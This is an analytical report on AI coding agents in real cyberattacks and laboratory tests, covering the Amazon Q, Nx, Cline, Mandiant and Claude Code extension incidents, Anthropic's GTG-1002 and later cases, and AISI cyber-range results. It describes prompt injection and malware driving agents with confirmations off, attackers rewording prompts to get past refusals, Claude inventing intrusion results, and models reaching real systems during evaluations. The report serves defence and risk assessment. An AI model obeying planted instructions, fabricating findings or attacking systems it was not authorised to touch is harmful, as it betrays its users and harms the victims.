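Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that programmers can add to Visual Studio Code as an extension. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the extension's build system held a GitHub token with overly broad permissions. An attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and an automated process then included that code in version 1.84.0. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) dates the release to 17 July. It also reports that someone claiming responsibility told the news site 404 Media they had proposed a change to the code four days before the release and had then received "admin credentials on a silver platter".

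The added code was meant to start the Amazon Q agent on the user's computer and tell it to wipe the system. According to the flaw's entry in a public catalogue, reproduced in releasealert.dev's *CVE-2025-8217*, the code ran when the extension started, but a syntax error stopped it from reaching the agent. AWS found no changes to any customer's systems. SC Media reports that people had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, but this figure covers every version since its launch.

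According to CyberInsider, the attacker claimed to be exposing "AI security theater". That motive is unconfirmed, and nobody knows whether Amazon Q would have carried out the instruction, because it never reached the model. An attacker who only wanted to destroy data would not have needed the agent, since code inside an extension can usually delete the user's files directly.

### The Nx packages, August 2025

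Nx is a set of tools for building software, installed about six million times a week. The attack on it began without AI. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account, reports that the project had an automated check that pasted the title of each proposed code change into a shell command. The attacker proposed a change whose title contained commands, and the check ran them with access to the repository. The attacker then stole the token that Nx used to publish its packages on npm.

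On 26 August the attacker began publishing poisoned versions, which stayed on npm for four hours. McCarty (2025) counts 19 versions of eight packages in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*. Each contained a script that ran when somebody installed the package and collected GitHub tokens, npm tokens and environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords. The script then used GitHub's command-line tool to create a public repository in the victim's own account and uploaded the collected data there. Security researchers call the attack "s1ngularity" after the names of these repositories.

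The script also looked for three agents that programmers run from the command line: Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with its confirmation requests switched off and asked it to list files that might contain secrets. The malware then tried to upload those files too.

This differs from the prompt injections described earlier because the attacker's program was already running with the user's privileges and could give the agent a request just as the user would. Even a model that perfectly separated its owner's instructions from outside data would have treated the request as its owner's, so it could have refused only because of the request's content.

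#### Why ask an agent to search?

Malware has searched computers for passwords for decades without a language model. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025), based on an interview with McCarty, compares using the victim's own agent for this search to "living off the land", in which intruders use trusted programs already on the victim's machine. Security software might notice an unfamiliar program reading through a home directory, but coding agents do this routinely.

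An agent can also adapt, which helps because programmers keep secrets in different places and a fixed list of locations will miss some of them. Deepwatch, a security company, argues that malware with AI is less likely to run out of options when something blocks its first attempt. The attacker also doesn't have to pay for the model or open an account with its developer, since the agent runs on the victim's subscription.

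The first version of the malware made little use of this flexibility. Its request specified which folders to search and which file types to look for, so an ordinary script could have done much the same job more reliably.

#### What the agents refused, and what they found

*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, measures how well the method worked. More than 1,700 users had secrets leaked, and Wiz collected the data from over a thousand of these leaks. About half of the victims had at least one of the three agents installed. Some of those agents failed for mundane reasons, such as an account without credit or a missing login.

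Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received. Amazon Q, which runs on Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its runs failed because its default settings confined it to its working folder. Many searches with all three agents covered only Nx's own folder and found 14 or 15 harmless files. Overall, the agents' searches led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases.

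The attacker kept rewording the request, apparently to get better results. McCarty, who works for the security company Safety, found at least four wordings, all published within about two hours. He later tested them on a Mac with Claude and Gemini. Each agent did what the attacker wanted every time with one wording and never with another, but the wordings that worked were different for each agent. McCarty concludes that the attacker had done little testing beforehand and was experimenting on real victims.

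Wiz links one of the later wordings to refusals by the models, but Claude complied with that wording in all of McCarty's tests. He ran each version only a few times, on one machine and three weeks after the attack, so his percentages are rough. Still, the disagreement suggests that a refusal on one computer is weak evidence of what the same agent will do on another.

The agents' searches contributed little to the theft. The attack leaked more than 2,000 working secrets, but Wiz found fewer than 100 of them in the roughly 20,000 files the agents had helped select. Most of the secrets in those files gave access to AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz saw no sign of stolen cryptocurrency, although the first wording of the prompt had targeted digital wallets.

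The worst damage came in two later waves. In the second wave, the attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public, from at least 480 accounts, and Wiz found thousands of working credentials in those repositories. From 31 August, a third wave exposed over 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation. The ordinary script had stolen the GitHub tokens, so both waves could have happened even if no victim had had an agent.

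The attacker gained more from slow clean-up than from the agents. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had removed the public repositories. Wiz contacted over 50 large organisations affected by the attack, and most had not known about it. The total number of infections is unknown because the malware published its findings only from machines that had GitHub's command-line tool.

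Okta calls the attack a turning point in the criminal use of AI. That description fits the technique, which few people had seen before, but the attacker would have achieved almost as much without the agents.

### Cline, February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose makers have reported five million installations. On 21 December 2025 they connected an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 to their GitHub repository, to read new issues and reply to them. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue. The software pasted the issue's title into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* later described this as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

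Nx had made almost the same mistake four months earlier, when it inserted a title written by a stranger into a shell command, though shell injection is an older kind of flaw that has a reliable fix.

The agent ran on a temporary machine and had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared a cache (a store of reusable files) with the process that built Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who controlled the agent could replace files in the cache, wait for the release process to load them, and steal the credentials for publishing new versions. The security researcher Adnan Khan found this flaw and describes it in *Clinejection*. He tested the first step on a copy of the repository, and Claude ran his code in every attempt.

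Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January and followed up several times without getting a useful reply. He published it on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. But while replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The next day, someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to hold working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had replaced them all.

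On 17 February somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It differed from the previous version only by an added instruction to install OpenClaw, the AI assistant with a marketplace that criminals were then filling with malicious skills. Cline replaced the release after about eight hours. By then people had downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to a StepSecurity count reported in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

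Nobody has proved that the attacker got the token by hijacking Cline's agent. Khan found failures in the nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February that suggested someone had tampered with the cache, perhaps using a tool Khan himself had published. He calls the agent the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. In its post-mortem, Cline attributes the theft to the same flaw but does not identify a GitHub issue containing the attacker's instruction.

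Cline describes the result as benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate project and the attacker delivered no malicious code. That understates the risk of a program that users didn't request and that can run commands on their computers. There are no reports of anyone exploiting the unwanted copies, but the attacker could have used the same release to install a password stealer.

### Mandiant's case, published in September 2026

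*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's incident-response company Mandiant, describes an intrusion at an unnamed business that provides software over the internet. An attacker hijacked an active session of an AI coding assistant on a programmer's workstation, and the assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned. It is unclear from the report whether the programmer approved the installation or the assistant installed the package without approval.

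The attacker then used the programmer's session to install an infostealer, a program that collects passwords and other secrets. The infostealer came in a poisoned package from PyPI, the public library of Python code. The package may or may not have been the one the assistant had recommended.

From this point the attacker needed only ordinary malware and stolen credentials. The attacker took GitHub tokens and released Shai-Hulud, the worm family that also includes ChainDrop, into about 100 of the company's internal repositories. The worm stole credentials stored there and the source code of the company's products. The attacker also poisoned one of the company's packages, and a second employee infected their computer by installing it.

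Mandiant did not publish the date of the intrusion or explain how the attacker took over the session, and no available evidence connects the case with the keyv outbreak in August, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026).

It is hard to say how much the agent mattered without knowing how the attacker took it over. If the attacker planted text that the agent read, they got in through the agent, and a company without one might have avoided the attack. But the attacker may already have controlled the workstation or the programmer's account. In that case they could have installed the infostealer themselves, and the agent's recommendation would mainly have made the installation look routine.

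According to the same report, a criminal group called UNC6780, or TeamPCP, caused many incidents in March 2026 and used prompt injection to manipulate coding assistants and AI security scanners. This is further evidence that criminals use such attacks against real companies, but Mandiant does not trace what any of the manipulated assistants did. The group also steals login details for AI tools and sells them to other criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*.

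### The Claude Code extension, October 2026

Cursor makes an AI code editor and runs a marketplace for its extensions. For about 11 hours on 29 October, that marketplace supplied a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. Cursor's *Security notice* reports that at most 5,000 users were affected. The notice first listed version 2.1.313, and *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that the company later added 2.1.312. Both versions were for Windows and macOS.

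OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that the attacker had added 66 lines of ordinary code that ran before the rest of the extension, and had left the Claude Code program itself unchanged. The added code sent details of the user and the machine to the attacker, added a login key for the attacker, and tried to open a connection through which the attacker could log in. It also set that connection to restart if it broke.

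The backdoor mostly failed because it needed to switch on the computer's remote login service, which usually requires administrator rights that the extension did not have. Cursor concludes that the attacker could not have logged in to those machines, although computers that already had remote login switched on may have been less safe. Cursor had the attacker's server taken offline and still told affected users to replace their credentials. Removing the extension might not be enough, because the malware installed scripts that could keep running without it.

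OpenSourceMalware initially reported that the official extension was compromised, and said its sample came from Open VSX, a separate registry. Later accounts contradict this. An Anthropic employee said the company's official channels were unaffected, and both Cursor and Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, said the malicious copy was in Cursor's marketplace. OpenSourceMalware did not know how the attacker published it. Cursor replaced its keys and rebuilt the marketplace, which suggests that the weakness was there.

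The attacker never gave Claude Code an instruction, and the same 66 lines could have gone into a spell-checking extension. Disguising the code as an extension for a popular coding agent gave the attacker a way to reach programmers and the credentials on their computers.

### How much of the harm depended on the agent?

An agent can be the attacker's way in, a tool the attacker uses once inside, or the product the victim installs. The table separates these roles and gives a judgement of what would have happened without the agent.

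| Incident | Way in | Tool | Product installed | Harm without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | No | Intended, but the call failed | Tampered Amazon Q extension | None occurred, but ordinary code could have deleted files |
| Nx, August 2025 | No | Yes, to search for secrets | No | Nearly all of it |
| Cline, February 2026 | Probably, through the agent that read issues | Probably, to reach the release process | Tampered Cline, which added OpenClaw | Perhaps none, unless the attacker had another way to the token |
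| Mandiant's case, published September 2026 | Unknown | Yes, to recommend a poisoned package | No | Unknown |
| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | No | No | Tampered Claude Code extension | All of it, if the attacker had chosen another popular extension |

Cline is the strongest example of an agent giving attackers a way in. If Khan's reconstruction is right, its agent gave strangers a route to the release process that they would not otherwise have had. The attack on Nx shows that an outsider could steal the same kind of token without any AI, so an agent like Cline's adds a new weakness to a type of system that already had several. Forever Security found an instruction file in October that would have been a second example, but the company's software stopped the agent before it installed anything.

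The agents have been unreliable tools for attackers, but the best evidence for this is the Nx attack, which is more than a year old. A more capable agent would probably search a computer better if it complied. Newer models are better at resisting planted instructions, but it is less clear whether this would help when malware poses as the user.

These five cases may also understate what attackers have done with agents. Investigators can identify a poisoned package by comparing it with the original, as they did with Cline and the Claude Code extension. But a hijacked agent's actions can look like its ordinary work, so an attack is easier to miss if no conventional malware follows, such as the worm in Mandiant's case.

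## How much of an intrusion can AI agents run without a human?

Most evidence about automation comes from operator misuse, in which attackers run their own agents, and from laboratory tests that imitate it. This evidence shows how much of an intrusion an agent can carry out for an attacker. A hijacked agent could in principle do the same within its owner's permissions.

In the real attacks, agents did most of the technical work, while people chose the targets and usually approved a few important steps. In tests published in December 2026, agents broke through a hardened network with no human help, although nobody was defending it.

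### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed attackers using Claude Code to break into networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

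The group had built a program that divided each intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and assigned them to many copies of Claude. The program kept track of the whole attack and used the results of one job to set the next. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. This deception worked until the persistence of the activity led to their detection.

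A person started each attack by entering a target. Claude looked for weaknesses, often in several organisations at once, and wrote up what it found. A person had to approve the move from scanning to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to copy out. Between those approvals, Claude worked largely alone. At one technology company, it searched the databases, pulled out the data and sorted it by intelligence value. It also kept detailed notes so that one operator could take over from another. Anthropic thinks the group later passed its access to other teams.

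GTG-1002 falls in the middle of the scale of automation, where the agent chooses the steps and a human approves the risky ones. In an earlier case from June 2025, which Anthropic called "vibe hacking", people still directed the work as it went along.

The group used almost no malware of its own. It relied on common open-source security-testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and focused its own programming on connecting them to Claude. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic regarded this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

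### How large was the human share?

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. It does not publish the calculation, but it gives two timed examples that readers can use to work out a rough share.

In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it, breaking in and exploring the systems behind it. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the break-in. If the human spends *h* minutes and the agent *a* minutes, the human share of their combined time is

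*h* / (*h* + *a*)

The human's share of the time was at least 2 / (2 + 240), or about 1%, which assumes the quickest review and the slowest agent. It was at most 10 / (10 + 60), or about 14%, which assumes the slowest review and the quickest agent. If longer jobs also took longer to review, the share was 3 or 4%. In the second example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database and a person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results, which also gives a range of about 1 to 14%.

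Only the top of each range overlaps with Anthropic's estimate of 10 to 20%, probably because the examples leave out human work done before or between the timed jobs, such as choosing targets, building the program and checking doubtful findings. Two to ten minutes is not long to verify several hours of work by an agent that invents results, so the operators either checked elsewhere or did not check very carefully. Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so its estimate also omits any work the operators did with other tools.

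However, the percentage of time people spend on an attack does not measure how much the attack depends on them. A person might spend only two minutes deciding whether to break into a foreign ministry, but the attack would stop without their approval.

### Was the report right?

Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's account when it appeared. They complained that the company had named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, traces such as the attackers' server addresses that others can use to look for the same intruders. Some objected that attackers had been automating scans and password tests with the same open-source tools for years, and that succeeding against only a handful of 30 targets was a poor result. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it sells AI and recommended using AI for defence.

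The complaint about evidence still stands. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists 26 techniques for the campaign, but cites only Anthropic's account for all of them. The entry is a useful index to that account but doesn't confirm it.

The pace of the activity, at times several operations per second, rules out a person typing each request. Anthropic says it also proves that the model was working autonomously, but an ordinary script can send requests just as fast. The better evidence is that Claude adapted its work to what it found in each network, though only Anthropic has the records of that.

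Later events have made the general picture much easier to believe. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen this increase in attacks since September 2026. Organisations in several sectors had told the NCSC of attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs direct AI agents through an intrusion, and security testers originally built them for their own use. Anthropic described this arrangement a year earlier, but this evidence comes from a government agency and from victims.

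The NCSC also supports the critics' view that GTG-1002's techniques were ordinary. It found that these attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. The agents worked faster and searched more exhaustively than people do, but they were noisy and therefore easy to detect. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be quieter. Any critics who concluded that attackers weren't really using agents in this way were wrong, though the 80 to 90% figure is still Anthropic's own estimate.

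### Three intrusions from later reports

On 10 May 2026 the security company Sysdig watched an intruder start from a single exposed program and steal a database in less than an hour (Alger, 2026, *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own*). The intruder got in through a flaw in a marimo notebook, a tool for writing and running code in a web browser, and collected the credentials for a cloud account. The intruder then used those credentials to search the account, found a login key, used it to reach another machine, and copied the database from there.

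Attackers have long used scripts to run intrusions quickly, so Sysdig's researchers had to show that a model was writing the commands during the attack. They pointed to four signs: the intruder improvised when copying a database it had not identified beforehand, a planning note appeared among the commands, the commands were in a form suited to a machine reading the results, and each step used the output of the previous one. A well-written script could produce the last two. The improvisation and the planning note are harder to explain without a model. The commands also arrived less than a second apart, from six internet addresses, which left no time for a person to approve each one.

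The stages after the break-in therefore belong near the top of the scale, because the agent chose the steps and apparently nobody approved them. The headline's "on its own" overstates the evidence, since Sysdig's four signs concern only what the intruder did once inside. A person may have picked the notebook, broken into it and then started the agent.

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a larger intrusion, part of a ransomware attack on an unnamed company. The attacker entered through a publicly reachable service. Agents then mapped the internal network, searched the company's code for passwords, obtained administrator credentials, and used the company's own build system to steal keys to its cloud accounts. They also set up several overlapping ways to get back in. The operation used more than 50 known techniques and took under ten hours. Unit 42 estimates that human teams would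 have needed about two weeks. The attacker also had the agents write the victim an 80-page report on its security failings.

The attacker also used stolen keys to run more work on the victim's AI services. This was still operator misuse, because the attacker was running their own agents on the victim's computing power.

Unit 42 calls the breach autonomous, but its diagram of the attack shows a human setting objectives and making "consequential decisions". It doesn't specify which decisions, so the case falls somewhere between the middle and the top of the scale. The attacker told Unit 42 about the agents during ransom negotiations, when exaggeration might have helped frighten the victim. But investigators found independent traces of the agents, including calls to several models at once and structured notes the agents left for one another. Those traces are good evidence that agents did the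 work, but weaker evidence that a person seldom stepped in.

The agents tried to plant backdoors in the files that define the company's cloud systems, but failed because the company had protected those files against unapproved changes.

The third case, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, is a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes agents that registered web domains, set up servers, sent deceptive emails and watched for victims who fell for them.

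Ordinarily, once security companies can recognise a piece of malware, its makers have to spend time changing it. GTG-20006 gave this job to AI agents. Some agents monitored whether security products detected the group's tools. When a product did, other agents altered, rebuilt and retested the malware until the products no longer recognised it. The new version then went onto a temporary server for use in the next attack.

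The rebuilding loop was the most autonomous part of the operation, because people mostly stepped in to revise the written instructions that drove it. It also suits automation unusually well, because the agent can see from a security product's reaction whether a change has worked, and a false claim of success would soon be found out. The group's intrusions were less automated. Agents ran commands on victims' systems and moved through their networks, but Anthropic says they did so "under the actor's direction".

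Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", the loop reverses the usual balance of effort, because attackers could now change their tools faster than defenders learn to recognise them. It gives no figures for how long the rebuilding took or how often the new versions escaped detection in real attacks. The loop also counters only defences that recognise the malware itself, and defenders can still detect a new version by what it does on a machine.

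### Where other attackers removed the human

In most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report, agents carried out or coordinated the work while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The company says that GTG-1002's operating model has since spread to every class of attacker it investigates. Some of the cases show which human approvals attackers can do without, but Anthropic picked the cases because they were notable, so they are not evidence of what a typical attack looks like.

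GTG-1002 required human approval between scanning and breaking in, but a criminal group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 did not. It ran an open-source testing platform against real organisations' web applications, with its agents set to find and exploit flaws. The agents worked without supervision and collected whatever credentials they found. Anthropic does not report how many break-ins resulted.

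The same group combined misuse with hijacking. It planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system that made it reveal its credentials, including keys to several AI services. The group then used the stolen keys to run its own attacks.

Another group, GTG-10007, automated work that comes before an intrusion. Its agents examined the software of network equipment for flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on laboratory copies, revising each one until it worked. They kept going while their operators were away. In one month, one of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, flaws that the equipment's makers did not know about. Claude has a record of inventing discoveries, so some of these may be false, but testing on a real copy of the product is a good way to weed those out. The operators took a more direct part in the break-ins themselves.

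### Laboratory tests without a human

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent can break into only by chaining many steps together. The researchers give the agent a goal and then leave it alone, so they know that nobody helped it, whereas investigators of a real attack have to guess at the human's role from the traces left behind.

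In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the full attack on The Last Ones, a range consisting of a company network of about 20 machines. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, from studying the network to taking full control, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had become the first to finish a second range, Cooling Tower.

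| Range and date of report | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
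| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be due to chance. The early ranges were also easier than real networks in several ways. They were small, AISI had deliberately left a way through them, and the agent started with access to the network. AISI notes that the ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and that an agent faced no penalty for setting off an alarm.

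AISI built Zero Energy to be harder. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and it took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network had stronger controls and no planted route, so the agents had to find a weakness that AISI did not know it had left. GPT-6.2 Astra found one in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra found one in all 11 runs that it completed, and a technical fault unrelated to the model ended its other run.

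Twelve successes out of 12 are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 22%, but the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July that never succeeded, is too large to be due to chance. AISI acknowledges that the older model might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

The attacks were also cheap. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The headline refers to the fastest run, which took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

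AISI observed both models going beyond known techniques by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. The NCSC's real cases involved only familiar weaknesses. An agent that needs a human once those run out is not fully autonomous, so these abilities matter for automation.

OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, among other possibilities, it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI considers its findings consistent with OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models that rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a study done with OpenAI, provides similar evidence from 226 separate hacking challenges on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

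### What the Zero Energy result leaves out

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make a model refuse such work. The result therefore measures what the models can do without them, and a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would not get the same help. The GTG-1002 case shows that attackers can sometimes get past a model's safeguards through prompting, but it involved a different model with different safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how well OpenAI's would work.

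Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test therefore can't show whether an agent would escape detection or keep its access on a live network. This is probably the most important gap, since the NCSC finds that today's agents generate a lot of activity that defenders can detect. An agent with 15 hours and no human opponent can try things that would alert a real security team. But Unit 42's attacker needed less than ten hours in a real company, and many companies have nobody watching at night.

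A mistake in the setup also gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords but in effect began as an attacker who already had a foothold. Since the earlier ranges also started the agent inside the network, none of these results measures how well an agent can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

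Some conditions made the task harder. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look up published flaws or download tools. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to search but also removed the careless employees and forgotten accounts that many intrusions depend on. AISI describes the result as a lower bound.

### Was the human needed, or chosen?

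Agents have now carried out every technical stage of an intrusion, from studying the target to stealing its data. In the reported attacks, the people still involved mostly made decisions. The table lists the main decisions and the best evidence on whether an agent can make each one without a human.

| Decision | Where a human made it | Where an agent acted without one |
|---|---|---|
| Which organisation to attack | All the criminal and espionage cases in which the choice is known | Safety tests in which agents strayed into real systems |
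| Whether to go from scanning to breaking in | GTG-1002 | GTG-50020's unsupervised testing platform |
| Whether to go further into the network | GTG-1002 | AISI's ranges, and apparently the marimo case |
| What data to take | GTG-1002 and most of Anthropic's 2026 cases | Apparently the marimo case |
| Whether a reported finding is real | GTG-1002 | GTG-20006's malware checks and GTG-10007's laboratory trials |
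| What ransom to demand | Apparently Unit 42's case | No example among these cases |

The only human check that the attackers of 2025 clearly needed was the one on findings, because Claude reported successes that had not happened. That check is less necessary when the agent can test a claim itself, for example by trying a password. No agent could have solved Zero Energy by inventing results, and two models solved it every time they finished a run. It is much harder for an agent to catch a false claim about a stolen document's value, so a person may still be necessary for that.

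The other approvals look like choices. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude was unable to go from scanning to breaking in without permission, and GTG-50020 later let its agents do so. A spy agency has good reasons to make that decision itself, since a clumsy break-in can alert a valuable target, and one in the wrong country can cause a diplomatic crisis. Criminals who want money from anyone who will pay have less to lose from a mistake.

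Agents don't strictly need people to choose the targets either, though people will presumably go on doing so because the attacks serve their purposes. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. In these episodes, as in Mythos 5's attack on two outside developers, no human picked the victim.

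Human approval takes little time when there are few targets. If each intrusion needs three approvals of two to ten minutes each, a campaign against 30 organisations takes three to 15 hours of a person's time, and one against 3,000 takes 300 to 1,500 hours. An espionage group can easily spare the time for 30 targets, but a criminal group that wants to attack thousands of companies at once has a strong reason to let the agents proceed without approval.

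## Does automation lower the skill an attacker needs?

An attack that takes little human time may still require expertise. Since early 2026, agents have probably greatly reduced the skill needed to break into badly protected systems. There is much weaker evidence that they help unskilled people break into well-protected systems or turn stolen data into money. Agents also make attacks cheaper, which may be the larger effect because it lets experienced criminals target victims they used to ignore.

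The usual argument has four steps:

1. An intrusion needs several distinct skills, such as finding a weakness, writing code that exploits it, and getting through an unfamiliar network.
2. Agents now supply many of those skills.
3. The attacker only has to choose a target and direct the agent.
4. Many more people can do that, so many more people can attack.

Intrusions generally require several skills. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an analysis of the GTG-1002 campaign by the think tank IAPS, points out that some stages hold up an attack far more than others. An agent that handles most stages well therefore doesn't make attacks possible for beginners if a remaining stage still needs an expert.

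### Hijacking an agent and running one

Attackers can use plain English both to hijack someone else's agent and to direct their own, but the two tasks require different skills.

Someone who can't program can still write an instruction convincing enough to hijack an agent. Lupinacci and colleagues needed only six versions of one text to get every model they tested to run malware in at least one setting. But newer models reject most such text, and entrants in the Gray Swan competition failed about 97% of the time. The attacker also needs something for the agent to install, which criminals can rent, and a place to put the text. Finding that place can be the hard part, and it can take technical knowledge. If Khan's reconstruction of the Cline attack is right, the intruder had to know how GitHub shares cached files between processes.

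GTG-50020, the criminal group that got an AI company's testing system to reveal its keys, had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms, according to Anthropic. It then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in about four days, with small adjustments for each. So an experienced group found the method, but it could then repeat the method quickly.

An attacker running their own agent can ask it in plain English to break into a company. They still need a model that won't refuse, and they have to judge whether the agent's reports are true and find a way to profit from the results. Most of the evidence about skill concerns attacks in which the attacker runs the agent.

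### Novices with and without AI

Exploit writing is the clearest example of a scarce skill that models now supply. When a software maker publishes a security fix, an attacker can study it to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Anthropic says this used to depend on the few people skilled in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, each of which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's public models, with their safeguards switched off, could also write exploits, but fewer. However, specialists set up these tests, so the results don't show what a beginner could do.

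*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of beginners that AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three chains of hacking challenges. Half of them could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

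Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. The effects on completion were generally not statistically significant, so chance could explain them, but a trial of this size could also miss a moderate effect. AI helped novices most with the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic knowledge and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every task. The AI's refusals also slowed people down. Half of those with AI received at least one refusal, and 40% of those who did had to follow up three or more times.

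The trial's results were out of date four weeks after it appeared. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while the human participants had been given eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers stepped in only when a process got stuck.

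The researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. That is a reasonable inference about these challenges, but the researchers directed the agent themselves, and no novice took part. The targets were also passive. One model saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had left on a target, so the reported times and costs may be slightly too low. A model may also help more readily with a training exercise than with an attack on a real company.

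Data from a hacking contest suggests that AI helps experts more than beginners. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams gained a good deal from AI, but less-skilled teams did worse. This is weaker evidence than the trial, because Hack The Box, which ran the contest, supplied the figures, and teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI. Still, a plausible reason for the pattern is that an expert can tell when an agent has gone wrong. That advantage should shrink as agents get better at checking their own work.

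### What the agent leaves to the attacker

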